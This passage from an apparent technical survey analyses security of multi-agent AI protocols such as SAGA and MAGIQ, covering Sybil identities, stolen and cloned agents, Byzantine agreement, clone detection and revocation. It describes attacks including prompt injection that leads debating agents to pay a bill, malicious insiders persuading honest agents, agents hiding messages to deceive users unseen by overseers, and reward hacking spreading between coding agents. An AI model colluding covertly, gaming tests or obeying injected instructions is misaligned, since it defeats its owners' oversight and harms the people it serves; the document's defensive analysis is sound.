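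The agent similarly needs to keep its message counts where a restore can't change them. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of protection for revoked memories. Each page of an agent's memory has a counter that rises when the owner revokes the page. The current counters stay outside the checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint can't make a revoked page valid again. ClawMMU is still a design, but an agent could protect its message counts and its list of used permissions in the same way.

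### Clones under new names

Clones that keep their parent's name share its counters, but a clone with a new name would have its own. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why such new identities are hard to prevent without a central authority. Strangers on a network can test whether two identities belong to different computers only by demanding resources from both, for example by setting each a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. An attacker with 50 times the computing power can answer for 50 identities. If the tests happen at different times, an ordinary computer can answer for any number of identities by solving the puzzles in turn. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails once the attacker controls enough members.

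SAGA has a central authority, the Provider, which requires every agent to register under a unique identity. Syros and colleagues conclude that this prevents Sybil attacks, but the protocol doesn't limit how many agents Alice may register once she has an account. Each agent needs its own name and its own combination of device, address and port, so she can register many from a single laptop by changing the name and port each time. The human check therefore hinders agents that try to register themselves, but not a dishonest owner. MAGIQ avoids the issue by assuming that owners are honest.

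A dishonest owner could exploit contact policies that match many agents at once. One rule in Carol's policy gives up to 25 one-time keys to any agent at company.com that no more specific rule covers. Suppose she has uploaded 100 keys and a dishonest colleague registers four agents. The Provider keeps a separate counter for each agent, so the four can take 25 keys each, leaving none for Alice's calendar agent, even though Carol's policy allows it 15. If each key yields a token for ten requests, the colleague can send 1,000 requests, compared with 250 from a single agent. The colleague must avoid the name "calendar_agent", because a more specific rule gives calendar agents only ten keys.

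MAGIQ has no shared stock of one-time keys to exhaust, but it also counts sessions separately for each pair of agents, so extra names would give an adversary extra sessions. They would also give it extra votes where agents vote on a decision.

The Provider could largely fix this by counting keys per owner, since it already records who registered each agent. The colleague's four agents would then share 25 keys. An honest owner's agents would also share 25 if they matched the same rule. To take all 100, an attacker would need to get four verified accounts by recruiting accomplices or stealing other owners' credentials.

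## One adversary controlling several agents

An attacker can collect identities by stealing agents from several honest owners instead of registering new ones. MAGIQ's attacker model treats all stolen agents as tools of a single adversary, even if unrelated thieves took them, because one attacker can do anything that several can. Suppose one thief controls Alice's calendar agent, another controls Bob's email agent, and neither knows about the other. An adversary who holds both agents can run each thief's program separately, with no communication between them. The honest agents then receive the same messages they would get from the two thieves, so the adversary breaks a limit exactly as often as the thieves would. A limit that withstands any one adversary controlling all the stolen agents therefore also withstands separate attackers.

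The reverse isn't true. Two thieves who never meet can't combine what they have stolen, and one adversary can.

### What two stolen agents can do together

Suppose Carol's orchestrator may ask the company's finance agent for the draft budget but can't send email outside the company. Bob's email agent can write to anyone, but the finance agent's contact policy excludes it. An adversary who controls both can get the budget through the orchestrator and email it to a competitor through Bob's agent, which neither agent could do alone.

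The adversary can also send messages in the other direction, using what it found in Bob's mailbox to write a request and sending it to the finance agent from the orchestrator. The finance agent's policy checks which agent sent the message, and the orchestrator has permission. Neither SAGA nor MAGIQ restricts where the content came from. Schroeder de Witt warns more generally of coordinated attacks in which each agent's actions look innocuous to an overseer who views them individually.

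An adversary who controls several agents can also defeat protections that divide a secret or a decision among them. Suppose five agents each hold a share of Carol's payment password. If a different thief holds each agent, none of them learns anything about the password, but one adversary who holds all five gets it. A rule that two agents must approve each large payment likewise gives no protection when one adversary holds both agents' keys.

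An adversary that controls two agents with different owners can choose which owner takes the blame for a harmful request, because it can send the request from either agent. It can also open a genuine MAGIQ session between the two agents and fill it with any text. The record would contain valid signatures and authentication tags for a conversation that the agents would not otherwise have had.

MAGIQ doesn't enforce a message budget in a session between two stolen agents, because neither will refuse the other's messages. This probably does little harm to the honest agents, since the adversary could pass the same information between its agents outside MAGIQ. The stolen agents' owners may lose more, because the two agents could keep calling paid language models until somebody stops them. Avizheh and colleagues intend the budgets partly to limit the costs that agents run up.

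### A corrupted orchestrator with a corrupted responder

Suppose the orchestrator plans a task with four other agents: Alice's calendar agent, Bob's email agent, the finance agent and a room-booking agent. Carol allows 40 messages, divided into four hash chains of ten. The adversary controls the orchestrator and the email agent from the start. MAGIQ's published proof does not cover this combination, so the limits below follow from the protocol's checks, not its theorem.

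Each of the three honest agents still checks the Provider's permission, Carol's signature, the hash chain made out in its name, and its owner's limits, just as it would with an honest orchestrator.

Because the adversary draws up the plan, it decides which agent each chain names. The email agent will accept messages without a chain, so the adversary can assign all four chains to the honest agents. It can then send them at most 40 messages in total on this plan, instead of the 30 that an even division would allow. If it assigns two chains to the calendar agent and Alice accepts at most 15 messages, the calendar agent stops at 15.

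The email agent also has its own permissions. If it may open one session of ten messages with each honest agent, the adversary can send another 30 messages, provided that Bob's software signs the budgets. The adversary's total budget is therefore the sum of the stolen budgets.

Carol's time limit for the whole task is weaker. As in a two-agent session, her signature doesn't cover it, and each honest agent starts its own clock when its session opens. If Carol allows one hour for the task and each honest agent's owner allows one hour per session, a corrupted orchestrator could run the three sessions one after another and take three hours.

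The honest agents also can't stop the adversary from using what they tell one corrupted agent to help another. Suppose the adversary controls the orchestrator and the email agent. When the calendar agent encrypts Alice's free hours for the orchestrator, the adversary can read them and immediately use them to make the email agent's next message to the finance agent more convincing.

### How many liars a group can tolerate

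Message limits protect each honest agent separately, but agents that have to settle on a common answer also depend on how many of the others are lying. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that without signatures, a group needs at least 3t + 1 members to tolerate t liars. Lamport later recalled that people had generally assumed a group of three computers could tolerate one faulty member. The same three researchers retold the problem with generals, some of them traitors, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which gave Byzantine behaviour its name.

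To see why three agents aren't enough, suppose the orchestrator tells the calendar and email agents when a meeting starts, and one of the three may be corrupted. The calendar and email agents can compare the times they received. Honest agents must record the same time, and if the orchestrator is honest, that must be the time it sent.

| Corrupted agent | What the agents send | What the honest agents record |
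|---|---|---|
| Email agent | The orchestrator tells both 3 pm; the email agent claims it heard 4 pm | The calendar agent must record 3 pm |
| Calendar agent | The orchestrator tells both 4 pm; the calendar agent claims it heard 3 pm | The email agent must record 4 pm |
| Orchestrator | It tells the calendar agent 3 pm and the email agent 4 pm; both repeat this truthfully | The calendar agent records 3 pm and the email agent 4 pm |

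When the orchestrator is corrupted, the calendar agent receives the same messages it would receive if the orchestrator were honest and the email agent were lying. It must record 3 pm in that case, so it records 3 pm here too. By the same reasoning, the email agent records 4 pm, and the two honest agents disagree. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the corrupted orchestrator can keep sending each agent what an honest orchestrator would send if the other agent were lying.

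The argument extends to more agents. If three of nine agents are corrupted, we can divide the nine into three groups of three, with the corrupted agents together in one group, and treat each group as a single agent. The corrupted agents have to keep their lies consistent, which is easy when one adversary controls all three.

Adding a fourth agent lets the honest agents agree despite one liar. Suppose a corrupted orchestrator tells the calendar and room-booking agents 3 pm and the email agent 4 pm. The three then tell one another what they heard, so each has the same three reports and records the majority, 3 pm. If the orchestrator had sent three different times, all three would have seen no majority and recorded "no meeting". If the orchestrator is honest and the email agent lies about what it heard, the calendar and room-booking agents still each have two true reports and one false one.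 For t liars, Pease and colleagues' algorithm needs t + 1 rounds of messages.

### What signatures change

If the orchestrator signs the time, the email agent can no longer claim to have heard a different one. A corrupted orchestrator can still sign two different times, but the honest agents can show each other both signatures. Pease and colleagues showed that if nobody can forge signatures, the honest agents can agree on what a sender said, however many liars there are.

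Dolev and Strong developed the practical form of this result in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (1983). As the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) states their theorem, n parties can agree on a sender's message in t + 1 rounds even if any t < n of them are corrupted, with total communication at most proportional to n²t. Earlier algorithms needed exponentially many messages.

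In round r, an agent accepts a time only if the time carries signatures from r different agents, including the orchestrator. The agent then adds its own signature and sends the time to everyone.

Suppose the adversary controls the orchestrator and the email agent, so t is 2 and the method takes three rounds. The orchestrator has announced 3 pm, and the adversary wants to send a second time, 4 pm, to the calendar agent alone. With the two stolen keys, it can sign 4 pm twice and send it to the calendar agent in round two. The calendar agent accepts the message, adds a third signature and passes it to the room-booking agent in round three. Both honest agents now know that the orchestrator signed two different times, so both record "no meeting". If the adversary waits until round three, it needs three signatures but has only two keys.

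The extra round is needed because the adversary can pool the keys of the agents it corrupts. It can secretly produce up to t signatures with them, so t + 1 signatures must include one from an honest agent, which will already have told the others. In their earlier conference paper, *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong proved that no exchange of information can guarantee agreement in fewer than t + 1 rounds. Randomised methods can be faster on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes one that takes an expected 10 rounds against a static adversary and 16 against a powerful adaptive one, however large the group, as long as most members are honest.

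Signatures don't remove the need for an honest majority in a vote. Suppose five agents vote on a time and three are corrupted. Each agent can sign its vote and broadcast it, so the honest agents all see the same list, but the three corrupted votes decide the result.

| Task | Agents needed to tolerate t corrupted | Corrupted agents that a group of ten tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without signatures | 3t + 1 | 3 |
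| A signed majority vote | 2t + 1 | 4 |
| Agreement on what one sender signed | More than t | Up to 9 |

Agents that use one set of keys in many conversations at once face another risk. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that even two simultaneous runs of an authenticated agreement protocol with a common set-up can't tolerate a third or more of the parties being corrupted, because the adversary can carry signed messages from one run into the other. Including a unique run identifier in every signed message prevents this, and MAGIQ's session identifiers could serve the purpose.

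### What a group loses without an honest majority

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips when Half the Processors Are Faulty* (Richard Cleve, 1986) showed that two parties who don't trust each other can't toss a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents both want the last free meeting room. Alice's agent picks a bit, combines it with a random number and sends a hash of the result, which fixes the bit without revealing it. Bob's agent sends a bit of its own. Alice's agent then reveals its bit, and Alice gets the room if the two bits differ.

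Alice's agent learns the result before Bob's does. If the bits match, which would give Bob the room, a corrupted agent on Alice's side can stay silent and pretend that its connection has failed. If Bob's agent then tosses a coin alone, Alice gets the room with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Bob's agent could instead take the room whenever Alice's goes silent, but then an adversary who controls the network could give Bob the room by blocking a message from Alice's agent when it is honest.

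Cleve proved that longer protocols reduce this advantage but can't remove it. At each point, each agent needs a backup result in case the other stops. Before the agents exchange any messages, their backups are independent coin tosses, so they match half the time. By the end, the backups must always match, so in a protocol with s messages, some message must raise the chance of a match by at least 1/(2s). An agent can bias the other's result by roughly this much if it stops near that message when its own backup is unfavourable.

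The same argument applies when half of a group is corrupted, because the adversary can run its half as one party and the honest half acts as the other. Without an honest majority, cryptographers can still keep honest parties' inputs private, but they can't in general guarantee that everyone receives the result, because the adversary may learn it first and stop participating before the others learn it.

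### When agents fall together

A threshold is useful only if the number of corrupted agents usually stays within it. Without signatures, ten agents can tolerate at most three liars. If an attacker corrupts each agent independently with probability 0.1, the chance of corrupting four or more is about 1.3%. If all ten use the same model and a single attack works on all of them or none, that chance is 10%, nearly eight times as high.

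Adding agents helps only if they are compromised independently. A hundred agents can tolerate 33 liars, and the chance that 34 or more are compromised independently is less than one in a billion. If all of them are compromised together, the chance of exceeding that limit is still 10%.

The benefit of using several models depends on how the agents are divided among them. The table again assumes ten agents. Each model is compromised independently with probability 0.1, which compromises every agent that uses it.

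| Models | Agents on each model | Chance that four or more agents fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 19% |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 1 each | 1.3% |

Two models are worse than one here because the loss of either exceeds the limit. Diversity helps only when no single model runs more than three of the agents. These figures are calculated from an invented probability. Real agents also share frameworks, hosting companies and owners, so they can be corrupted together even if their models differ.

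Measurements give qualified support for using a diversity of models. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) concludes that using more underlying models can improve security, but adding agents to a group reduced the success of attacks only slightly. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) cautions that mixed groups are neither always safer nor always more dangerous. Adding a model from another supplier reduces dependence on the first supplier, but the new model may be the compromised one.

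A shared document can also corrupt a whole group. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for debating agents, includes a task that authorised agents only to update an address. An injected instruction told them to open a file containing a bill. An agent working alone read the file but only changed the address. In a group of five, two agents at first recommended paying the bill, but after a debate all five recommended it, and the system sent the money.

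### Experiments with malicious members

The agreement theorems assume that honest members follow a fixed algorithm, which language models that try to agree by talking may not do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of agents tried to settle on a number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a reason, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, and failed if they hadn't done so after 50 rounds. The honest agents succeeded if they all held the same number and one of them had started with it.

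With no malicious members, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. Just telling the agents that some members might be malicious reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. A single malicious agent made the success rate collapse, mostly because the group ran out of time and only rarely because it settled on a bad number. Groups with up to three malicious agents were within the classical limit. The malicious agents also had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't defeat the group by telling different agents different things, as one traitor can in a group of three. These failures are therefore better evidence about improvised agreement between small models than about the theorems, and ordinary code running a classical algorithm would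 have avoided them.

The theorems also don't protect honest agents from persuasion. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one malicious insider in a debate with three honest agents, so the group had the four members (3t + 1) needed to tolerate one liar. The honest agents used Qwen3.5-9B to answer multiple-choice questions. The accuracy of the majority vote fell from 69% to 25%, even though only the honest agents' final answers were counted. A monitoring model flagged the insider in 13% of debates, compared with 59% for the strongest earlier attack. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack largely restored their accuracy.

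An insider can sometimes mislead other agents without lying. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, describes work showing that individually truthful reports can still lead a group to a false conclusion. Checking each message for accuracy wouldn't prevent this.

In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested coordination directly by comparing malicious agents that worked together with ones that didn't. Five GPT-4o agents, three of them malicious, each proposed an answer, debated for one round and reported to an orchestrator, which gave the final answer. The researchers counted how often the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one.

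| Behaviour of the three malicious agents | Right answers that became wrong | Tasks with unauthorised reads or writes |
|---|---|---|
| All argue for the same wrong answer | 28.30% | 49% |
| Each picks its own wrong answer | 11.32% | 52% |
| Each tells different agents different things | 5.66% | 74% |

Coordination made the attack on accuracy two and a half times as successful. But the samples are small. The percentages correspond to 15, 6 and 3 of 53 tasks. Even with a single malicious agent, which has nobody to coordinate with, the first two settings still differed, at 14.81% and 7.55%. The figures for unauthorised actions also need careful reading, because in one example the orchestrator created a file nobody had asked for while still giving the right answer.

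A malicious majority usually lost these debates because the orchestrator weighed the evidence instead of counting votes. At most 3.26% of honest agents that started with the right answer changed to a wrong one. With stronger models, the coordinated attack's success rate fell to 6.90% (GPT-5) and 3.28% (GPT-6 Astra). However, the design depends on a trusted orchestrator. When the researchers corrupted it, every attack on accuracy succeeded, as expected, since the orchestrator can ignore the debate and write the answer itself.

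The single insider in *Persuasion from Within* did more damage than three colluding agents in *MADBench*. The honest agents in *Persuasion from Within* used a much smaller model, the insider was trained to persuade, and no orchestrator checked the evidence. A threshold based only on the number of malicious members can't account for such differences.

Some defences add new weaknesses. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier method that gives more weight to agents reporting high confidence, because a malicious agent can claim to be certain. In the paper's own method, the agent receiving each answer estimates how far to trust it.

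### Cheating that spreads without an adversary

Agents can also start breaking rules together when nobody directs them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code, report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

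Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. After one agent cheated, 61 of 80 others also cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

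Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

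Vaid planted the first cheat in most but not all of the experiments. In one set of teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. They did so because their instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Treating these cheaters as a single coordinating adversary overstates how well they worked together, since they shared no keys or plan. Assuming a fixed number of corrupted agents understates the problem, because the number can grow. If 30% of the 191 free agents cheat, one planted cheater has led to about 58 in total. All of them count as corrupted under the definitions used in security proofs, although nobody stole anything from them.

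### Keeping corrupted agents apart

Assuming a single adversary is cautious when the aim is to protect honest agents, but the assumption fails when the aim is to stop dishonest agents from cooperating. Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents bid against each other in a sealed auction, and both would like to agree on a low price. They may have no way to talk except through the auction's messages.

Those messages may be enough. When a protocol asks an agent for a random number, the agent can send an encrypted bid instead, and nobody without the key can tell the difference. An agent could send such a message in MAGIQ's r₁ at the start of every session. Agents that communicate in language can hide even more information in their choice of words. Schroeder de Witt describes two malicious agents that use hidden messages on a public board to coordinate how they deceive a human user, while an overseer sees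 nothing wrong.

A protocol can give corrupted agents a hidden channel to each other and still satisfy a standard security proof. This is because the simulator in the ideal world controls all the corrupted agents and can already pass information between them.

*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Matt Lepinski, Silvio Micali and abhi shelat, 2005) treats corrupted parties as separate adversaries. In the ideal world, they can communicate only through the task itself, for example through the bids that everyone sees. A protocol is collusion-free if it gives them no further way to coordinate. Ordinary messages can't achieve this in general, because a party with any choice in what to send can use that choice to pass hidden information. The paper's construction uses physical envelopes and applies to tasks in which everyone can observe the players' actions.

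*Collusion-Preserving Computation* (Joël Alwen and colleagues, 2012) extends the idea to protocols that run alongside others. Its definition allows for whatever channels the parties already have and requires that the protocol add no new opportunities to collude. One way to meet this requirement is to send all messages through a mediator that replaces their random parts before passing them on. SAGA and MAGIQ have no mediator between agents, which talk directly once the Provider has introduced them. A mediator for AI agents would also have to rephrase their sentences, and some hidden information might survive the rephrasing.

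In *Universally Composable Security with Local Adversaries* (2012), Ran Canetti and Margarita Vald proposed a framework with separate adversaries at different places in the network. They showed that it can express properties that a framework with a single adversary can't, including some forms of anonymity and deniability and the confinement of information to one part of a system. For example, Carol might want to guarantee that a compromised agent in the finance department can't pass the budget to a compromised agent in the mail system. This guarantee is meaningless if a single adversary controls both agents, because whatever one learns, the other knows too.

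Such guarantees are probably unachievable for agents on the open internet, because two thieves can always find another website on which to exchange messages. The guarantees make more sense in closed environments, where the operator controls every connection. Even there, one thief may take both agents, so the operator would also need limits that hold against a single adversary controlling both.

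## Detecting a theft and shutting the thief out

Alice can't revoke a stolen agent until she knows about the theft, and a careful thief leaves the original running normally. If the thief only reads the copied files, Alice may see no sign of the theft. But once the thief starts sending messages through the clone, its history diverges from the original's, and anyone who can compare the two may find a contradiction.

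### Counting messages

Suppose Alice's calendar agent numbers its messages to Carol's orchestrator, and a thief copies the agent after message 7. If the original sends messages 8, 9 and 10 and the clone then sends its own message 8, the orchestrator can detect that the numbering has gone backwards. It can also detect this if the clone sends several messages first and the original follows.

Honest devices can also lose count. *Clone Detection in Secure Messaging* (Cremers, Fairoze and colleagues, 2020) describes a counter for messaging apps that tolerates two common failures. In the first, a device sends a message but fails to save the new count, so it reuses the old number. The receiver therefore accepts a repeated number and raises an alarm only if a number is lower than the last one. In the second, a device loses all its data and has to start a new session. Each message carries an authentication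 tag made with the current session's key. If a clone pretends to have lost its data and starts a new session, the original's next message will carry a tag from the old session, which exposes the clone.

Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that this method never raises a false alarm if messages arrive in order. The counter and tag add 36 bytes to each message. The method can miss clones, though. If the original has just sent message 8 and the clone sends a single message also numbered 8, the clone looks like a device that failed to save its count. The proof also assumes that the thief uses the stolen copy through the app's normal interface. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) describes a variant of the Signal messaging protocol meant to counter a stronger attacker, who controls the network and once had access to all the secrets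 on a user's device.

MAGIQ's hash chains could detect clones in a similar way. If both copies of the calendar agent use the same chain with the orchestrator, the second copy to use it will reveal a value the orchestrator has already seen. The orchestrator rejects the message, but the published steps don't include warning Alice so that she can revoke the agent.

Checkpoints would complicate this kind of detection. The rules that Cremers and colleagues propose allow a device to repeat its last message number, but not to return to an earlier one. An agent whose software restores an earlier state might go back from message 7 to message 3, which would raise a false alarm. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep its count outside its checkpoints.

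A counter also can't detect a clone that contacts different partners than the original does. If the original talks only to the orchestrator and the clone only to Bob's email agent, each partner sees a consistent history. Cremers and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which each party publishes certificates for its temporary keys in a shared log that nobody can erase, and checks the log for entries it didn't make.

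The Provider already holds much of the information that such a log would need, because it counts sessions in MAGIQ and one-time keys in SAGA. If Alice's records show that her agent has opened four sessions with Bob's agent and the Provider has counted six, somebody else has probably opened two. Neither protocol includes this comparison, which would require Alice to keep her records where an intruder on her laptop can't edit them.

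### Random witnesses

Sensor networks face a similar problem. An attacker can capture a cheap sensor, copy its keys to other devices and place these in the network. *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* (Parno, Perrig and Gligor, 2005) describes how to detect the copies by their locations. Each sensor signs a claim about where it is, and its neighbours pass the claim on. Two claims from the same sensor that give different locations are evidence of a clone.

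A clone is detected only if some device receives both of the conflicting claims. A central base station finds every conflict if all the reports reach it, but the attacker can target the station. Neighbours can't detect clones that are far apart. Sending every claim to every sensor works, but it takes about n² messages for n sensors, or 100 million for 10,000 sensors. Choosing a few fixed witnesses for each sensor takes fewer messages, but the attacker can work out which sensors they are and capture them. Parno and colleagues therefore choose the witnesses at random.

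Suppose each claim reaches 100 random witnesses in a network of 10,000. Each witness to the second claim has a 99% chance of not having seen the first, so the chance that none of the 100 saw both is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The network therefore detects two copies about 63% of the time. With three copies, the chance rises to about 95%, because any of three pairs could share a witness. If the sensors choose new witnesses in each round, the chance of detecting two copies within five rounds is over 99%.

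Location would be a poor test for AI agents, because Alice may take her laptop to a café and a clone can lie about where it runs. The method could use any other claim that an honest agent should make only once. For example, Carol's orchestrator should use each single-use signing key with only one recipient. Five copies could use the same key with five recipients unnoticed, but if each recipient reported the key and session to the Provider, the second report of that key would reveal the reuse.

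Recipients who didn't trust the Provider could send their reports to random agents instead. If each of the five uses of the key is reported to 100 witnesses among 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one witness sees two of the reports is over 99.99%. The chance of detecting that all five uses are unrelated to one honest session is hard to state. Recipients may also have accepted harmful messages before a witness sees two reports. To prevent this, they would have to check a shared record before accepting the key.

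### Credentials that expose reuse

Some credentials reveal their holder's identity if used too often. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) presents a system in which a user can anonymously prove their right to a service up to n times in each period. The user holds a dispenser of n electronic tokens and shows a different one each time.

A simplified example shows how using a token twice can reveal the user's identity. Suppose the identity is the number 7 and the token contains the secret number 3. The service chooses a number c, and the user replies with 7 + 3c. If c is 2, the reply is 13, which many combinations of identity and secret could produce. If the user shows the same token again and c is 5, the reply is 22. The reply has risen by 9 while c has risen by 3, so the secret is 9 ÷ 3 = 3 and the identity is 13 − (3 × 2) = 7. Real systems use much larger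 numbers and also make the user prove that each reply is correct.

Camenisch and colleagues also allow for accidental reuse. The service can always recognise a reused token, but a user who reuses tokens only occasionally can remain anonymous.

SAGA and MAGIQ agents already identify themselves, so exposing their identity would add little, and if a thief overused Alice's tokens, it would expose Alice instead of the thief. The limit for each period would be more useful, because SAGA and MAGIQ have no limit that covers all of an agent's contacts together. If Alice's agent had 200 tokens a day for all its contacts, the original and its clones together could send only 200 requests a day. To enforce this limit, the contacts would have to check a shared list of used tokens before accepting each request.

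### Revoking a stolen agent

Once Alice deactivates her agent in SAGA, or Carol blocks it in her orchestrator's contact policy, an honest Provider stops giving it one-time keys.

What happens to access tokens the thief already has is less clear. Syros and colleagues write that a token stops working when its holder is deactivated or removed from the other agent's contact list. But in their protocol, the receiving agent checks tokens without contacting the Provider, so it may still accept a token that has been revoked. If a token issued at 10:50 lasts an hour and Alice deactivates her agent at 11:00, the thief could keep using the token until 11:50.

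A thief may be able to keep access for much longer by saving up one-time keys. The Provider gives out only one key per request, but nothing in the published steps prevents the thief from making several requests in a row. Neither the keys nor the Provider's signature on the agent's registration has an expiry date, so the thief could exchange the saved keys for new tokens after Alice deactivates the agent.

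The thief in the earlier example could send all 114 additional requests even after the revocation by collecting the 11 remaining keys early. This is an inference from the protocol, and Syros and colleagues don't test it.

As a remedy, an agent's contacts could require a recent statement from the Provider that the agent is still active. If each statement lasted ten minutes, an active agent would need to fetch six an hour and could show the same one to all its contacts. A thief couldn't get around this by blocking news of a revocation, because the old statement would still expire. But honest agents would also have to stop working if they couldn't reach the Provider.

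MAGIQ's published protocols cover registration, discovery and sessions, but not revocation. Alice can still stop the thief from opening new sessions, even with permissions saved from the Provider, by refusing to sign any more message budgets. The thief can use the rest of any open session, up to the other agent's time limit. Carol has less control over an orchestrator that holds a batch of single-use signing keys, because it can authorise new sessions without her.

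### Replacing keys and refreshing shares

Syros and colleagues recommend that owners regularly replace their agents' TLS and access-control keys. This limits the value of keys stolen without the owner noticing, but only if other agents stop accepting the old ones.

SAGA's published checks may not stop a thief from using Alice's old keys after new ones are registered. The receiving agent verifies the Provider's signature on the other agent's registration, but the signature doesn't show whether a newer registration exists. A thief could present the old registration with the old keys, and both sets of keys would work, at least until the old TLS certificate expired or the certificate authority revoked it.

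She also has to remove the intruder before she generates new keys. If malware is still running on her laptop, it can copy the new keys as soon as the agent stores them. Replacing the agent's keys also doesn't undo changes to its memory or cancel stolen passwords for outside services.

When several agents share a secret, they can replace their shares without changing the secret itself. Suppose three agents hold the number 42 as the shares 10, 25 and 7, using arithmetic that wraps around at 100. They add 30, 50 and 20 to their shares. These add up to 100, which wraps around to 0, so the total stays the same. The new shares are 40, 75 and 27, which still add up to 42. A thief who stole the 10 before the change and the 75 and 27 afterwards gets 12, which is useless for finding the secret.

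In practice, each agent would contribute its own random changes that add up to zero, so that no single agent knew them all. This protects Carol's shared payment password against a mobile adversary, unless the thief collects all the shares between two changes. The agents must also delete their old shares and send each other the changes over channels the thief can't read.

### Locking a thief out of a conversation

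Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt formally defined post-compromise security in *On Post-Compromise Security* (2016). A protocol with this property can protect communication with someone even after an attacker has stolen their secrets, whereas forward secrecy protects communication from before the theft.

The agents need new secrets to shut the thief out. If they calculate each session key by hashing the previous one, a thief who steals one key can calculate every key that follows. Cremers and colleagues explain that a thief can also reproduce any other update that uses only the stolen state and messages the thief can see.

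Signal uses a method called the double ratchet. If Alice's agent and the orchestrator used it, they would share a root key and each would also have a temporary secret. When Alice's agent switched from receiving to sending, it would choose a new secret y and send the public value gʸ. If x was the orchestrator's current secret, both could then calculate

new root key = KDF(old root key, gˣʸ),

where KDF is a function that derives new keys. A thief who had copied Alice's agent before this step would know the old root key but neither x nor y, and so couldn't calculate the new one. The thief might still be able to read replies that relied on Alice's old secret, so the agents would need to exchange messages in both directions before the thief was fully locked out.

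Exchanging new secrets protects the agents against a thief who stays passive during the exchange. But an active clone of an agent can join the exchange. If the clone writes to the orchestrator before the original does, the orchestrator updates its keys with the clone and locks out the original.

Even after the honest agents have exchanged new secrets, the clone may be able to return by pretending to have lost its data. If the orchestrator agrees to start again using the agent's long-term identity key, the clone can open a new conversation. Cremers and colleagues show that a protocol that tolerates complete data loss can't offer full post-compromise security.

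Researchers tested ten messaging apps. In each test, two users exchanged messages, and the researchers cloned one user's device. The original device continued the conversation while the clone was offline. The researchers then disconnected the original and brought the clone online.

| App | Messages the clone obtained from the period when it was offline | What happened when the clone joined |
|---|---|---|
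| Signal | None | The receiving device showed errors instead of messages |
| WhatsApp, Viber, Threema | None | The conversation continued normally |
| Olvid | None | The app blocked messages from the clone but not those to it |
| Skype private conversations | The first message to the cloned user | The app ended the conversation and informed both sides |
| Wire | The first two messages to the cloned user | The receiving device showed errors instead of messages |
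| Facebook Secret Conversations, Wickr | All messages to the cloned user | The conversation continued normally |
| Telegram X | All messages in both directions | The conversation continued normally |

Six of the ten apps let the clone continue without a warning, including three that used Signal's double ratchet or their own version of it. Cremers and colleagues suspect that developers weakened the protection so that users who lost data could keep talking. The tests are several years old, so the apps may behave differently now.

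AI agents would probably face the same choice more often, because their software crashes and restores old checkpoints. If an agent had to prove that it still had all its previous state, ordinary failures would interrupt its work, but a clone could also claim to have lost data if the other agent accepted any such claim. Requiring the owner to approve each fresh start would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the thief couldn't approve it too.

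SAGA and MAGIQ don't have this kind of protection against an active clone, because a thief with the agent's long-term keys can open a new TLS connection even without knowing what happened in earlier ones.

### Keys that a thief can use but not copy

If Alice keeps her agent's key in a hardware module, a thief on her laptop can request signatures but can't copy the key. A proxy can provide similar protection without special hardware in the laptop. It is a separate program, preferably on another machine, that holds the key and signs requests for the agent.

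Cohn-Gordon and colleagues treat temporary use of a protected key as a weaker kind of compromise than theft of the key itself. After the intruder loses access, the module or proxy can safely sign for the honest agent again. A proxy can also limit signatures per hour, record them, or ask Alice to approve unusual requests. If Alice's agent can account for only 12 of the 40 signatures in the proxy's record, she has evidence of misuse.

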